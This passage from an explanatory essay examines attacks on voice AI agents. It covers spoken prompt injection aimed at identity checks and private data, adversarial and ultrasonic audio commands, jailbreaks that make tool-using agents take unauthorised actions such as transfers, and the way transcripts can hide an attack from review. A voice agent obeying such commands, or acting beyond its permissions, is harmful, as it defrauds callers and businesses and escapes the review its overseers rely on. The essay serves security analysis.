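A hostile caller can attack a voice agent with ordinary speech. *Aegis* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, focuses on callers who try to get past an identity check or extract private data. Sharma (2026), in *Voice Agent Prompt Injection Testing*, a guide from the testing company Hamming, warns of callers who claim authority or gradually turn a valid request into an unsafe one. These methods require no access to the model's internals, and they work over any codec that carries intelligible speech.

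Spoken tricks are also easy to repeat. If one works on only 2% of calls, and calls are independent, a bot that makes 50 calls has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Optimising a sound for one model would have to improve those odds a great deal to be worth the effort, and the sound might stop working when the business changes its model.

Hiding the sound helps an attacker if an employee is listening to the call or someone may review the recording before the fraud is complete. Kassis and Hengartner treat fooling a human reviewer as optional, because a thief who has already moved the money may not care what an investigator hears later.

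The other reason to hide a command is to keep the caller from noticing it when the caller is the victim. But the attacker then has to catch the victim on a call with a useful agent, after the victim has passed its identity check. An attacker who has the victim's personal details could more easily phone the agent and impersonate the victim.

This argument leaves out that adversarial audio can force an answer, as CodecAttack did, as well as hide a request. If the agent refuses a spoken request, the caller might therefore try an optimised sound even when nobody is listening, at least against a business that runs an open model.

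### Larger rewards and missing records

Attackers may have more incentive to target voice agents as the agents gain tools. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that jailbreaking a voice assistant with tools can trigger unauthorised actions as well as harmful text. An attacker could also put a sound that works on any user's request into a popular recording, reaching many victims with the effort of making one sound.

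Mehta (2026), in *#38*, a newsletter on voice AI, reports that in September 2026 two personal agents, Instinct and Meta's Muse, gained the ability to phone businesses. If a voice agent answers, no person hears either side of the call. An attack is then less likely to be noticed, and there is no reason to hide it, since an agent at either end could speak a malicious instruction aloud.

Attacks may already have happened without leaving a recognisable record, because neither a transcript nor telephone audio preserves the ultrasound that carried a command. Sharma warns of a "clean transcript trap", in which the text looks harmless even though background speech or pressure on the call changed what the agent did. Whatever the cause, the result would probably appear in fraud statistics as an unauthorised transfer.

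How much the lack of reports means depends on how often someone would recognise an attack and publish it. If that happened for 1% of attacks, independently, the chance of seeing no reports after n attacks would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 attacks but only 0.004% for 1,000. The public record would then be compatible with dozens of hidden attacks but not with thousands. The 1% is a guess, and the true rate probably differs by method. If a customer disputes a cancellation, someone may play back the call, and they would then hear a plain ultrasonic command as a stranger's voice. Adversarial audio disguised as an echo or a bad connection would be much easier to miss.
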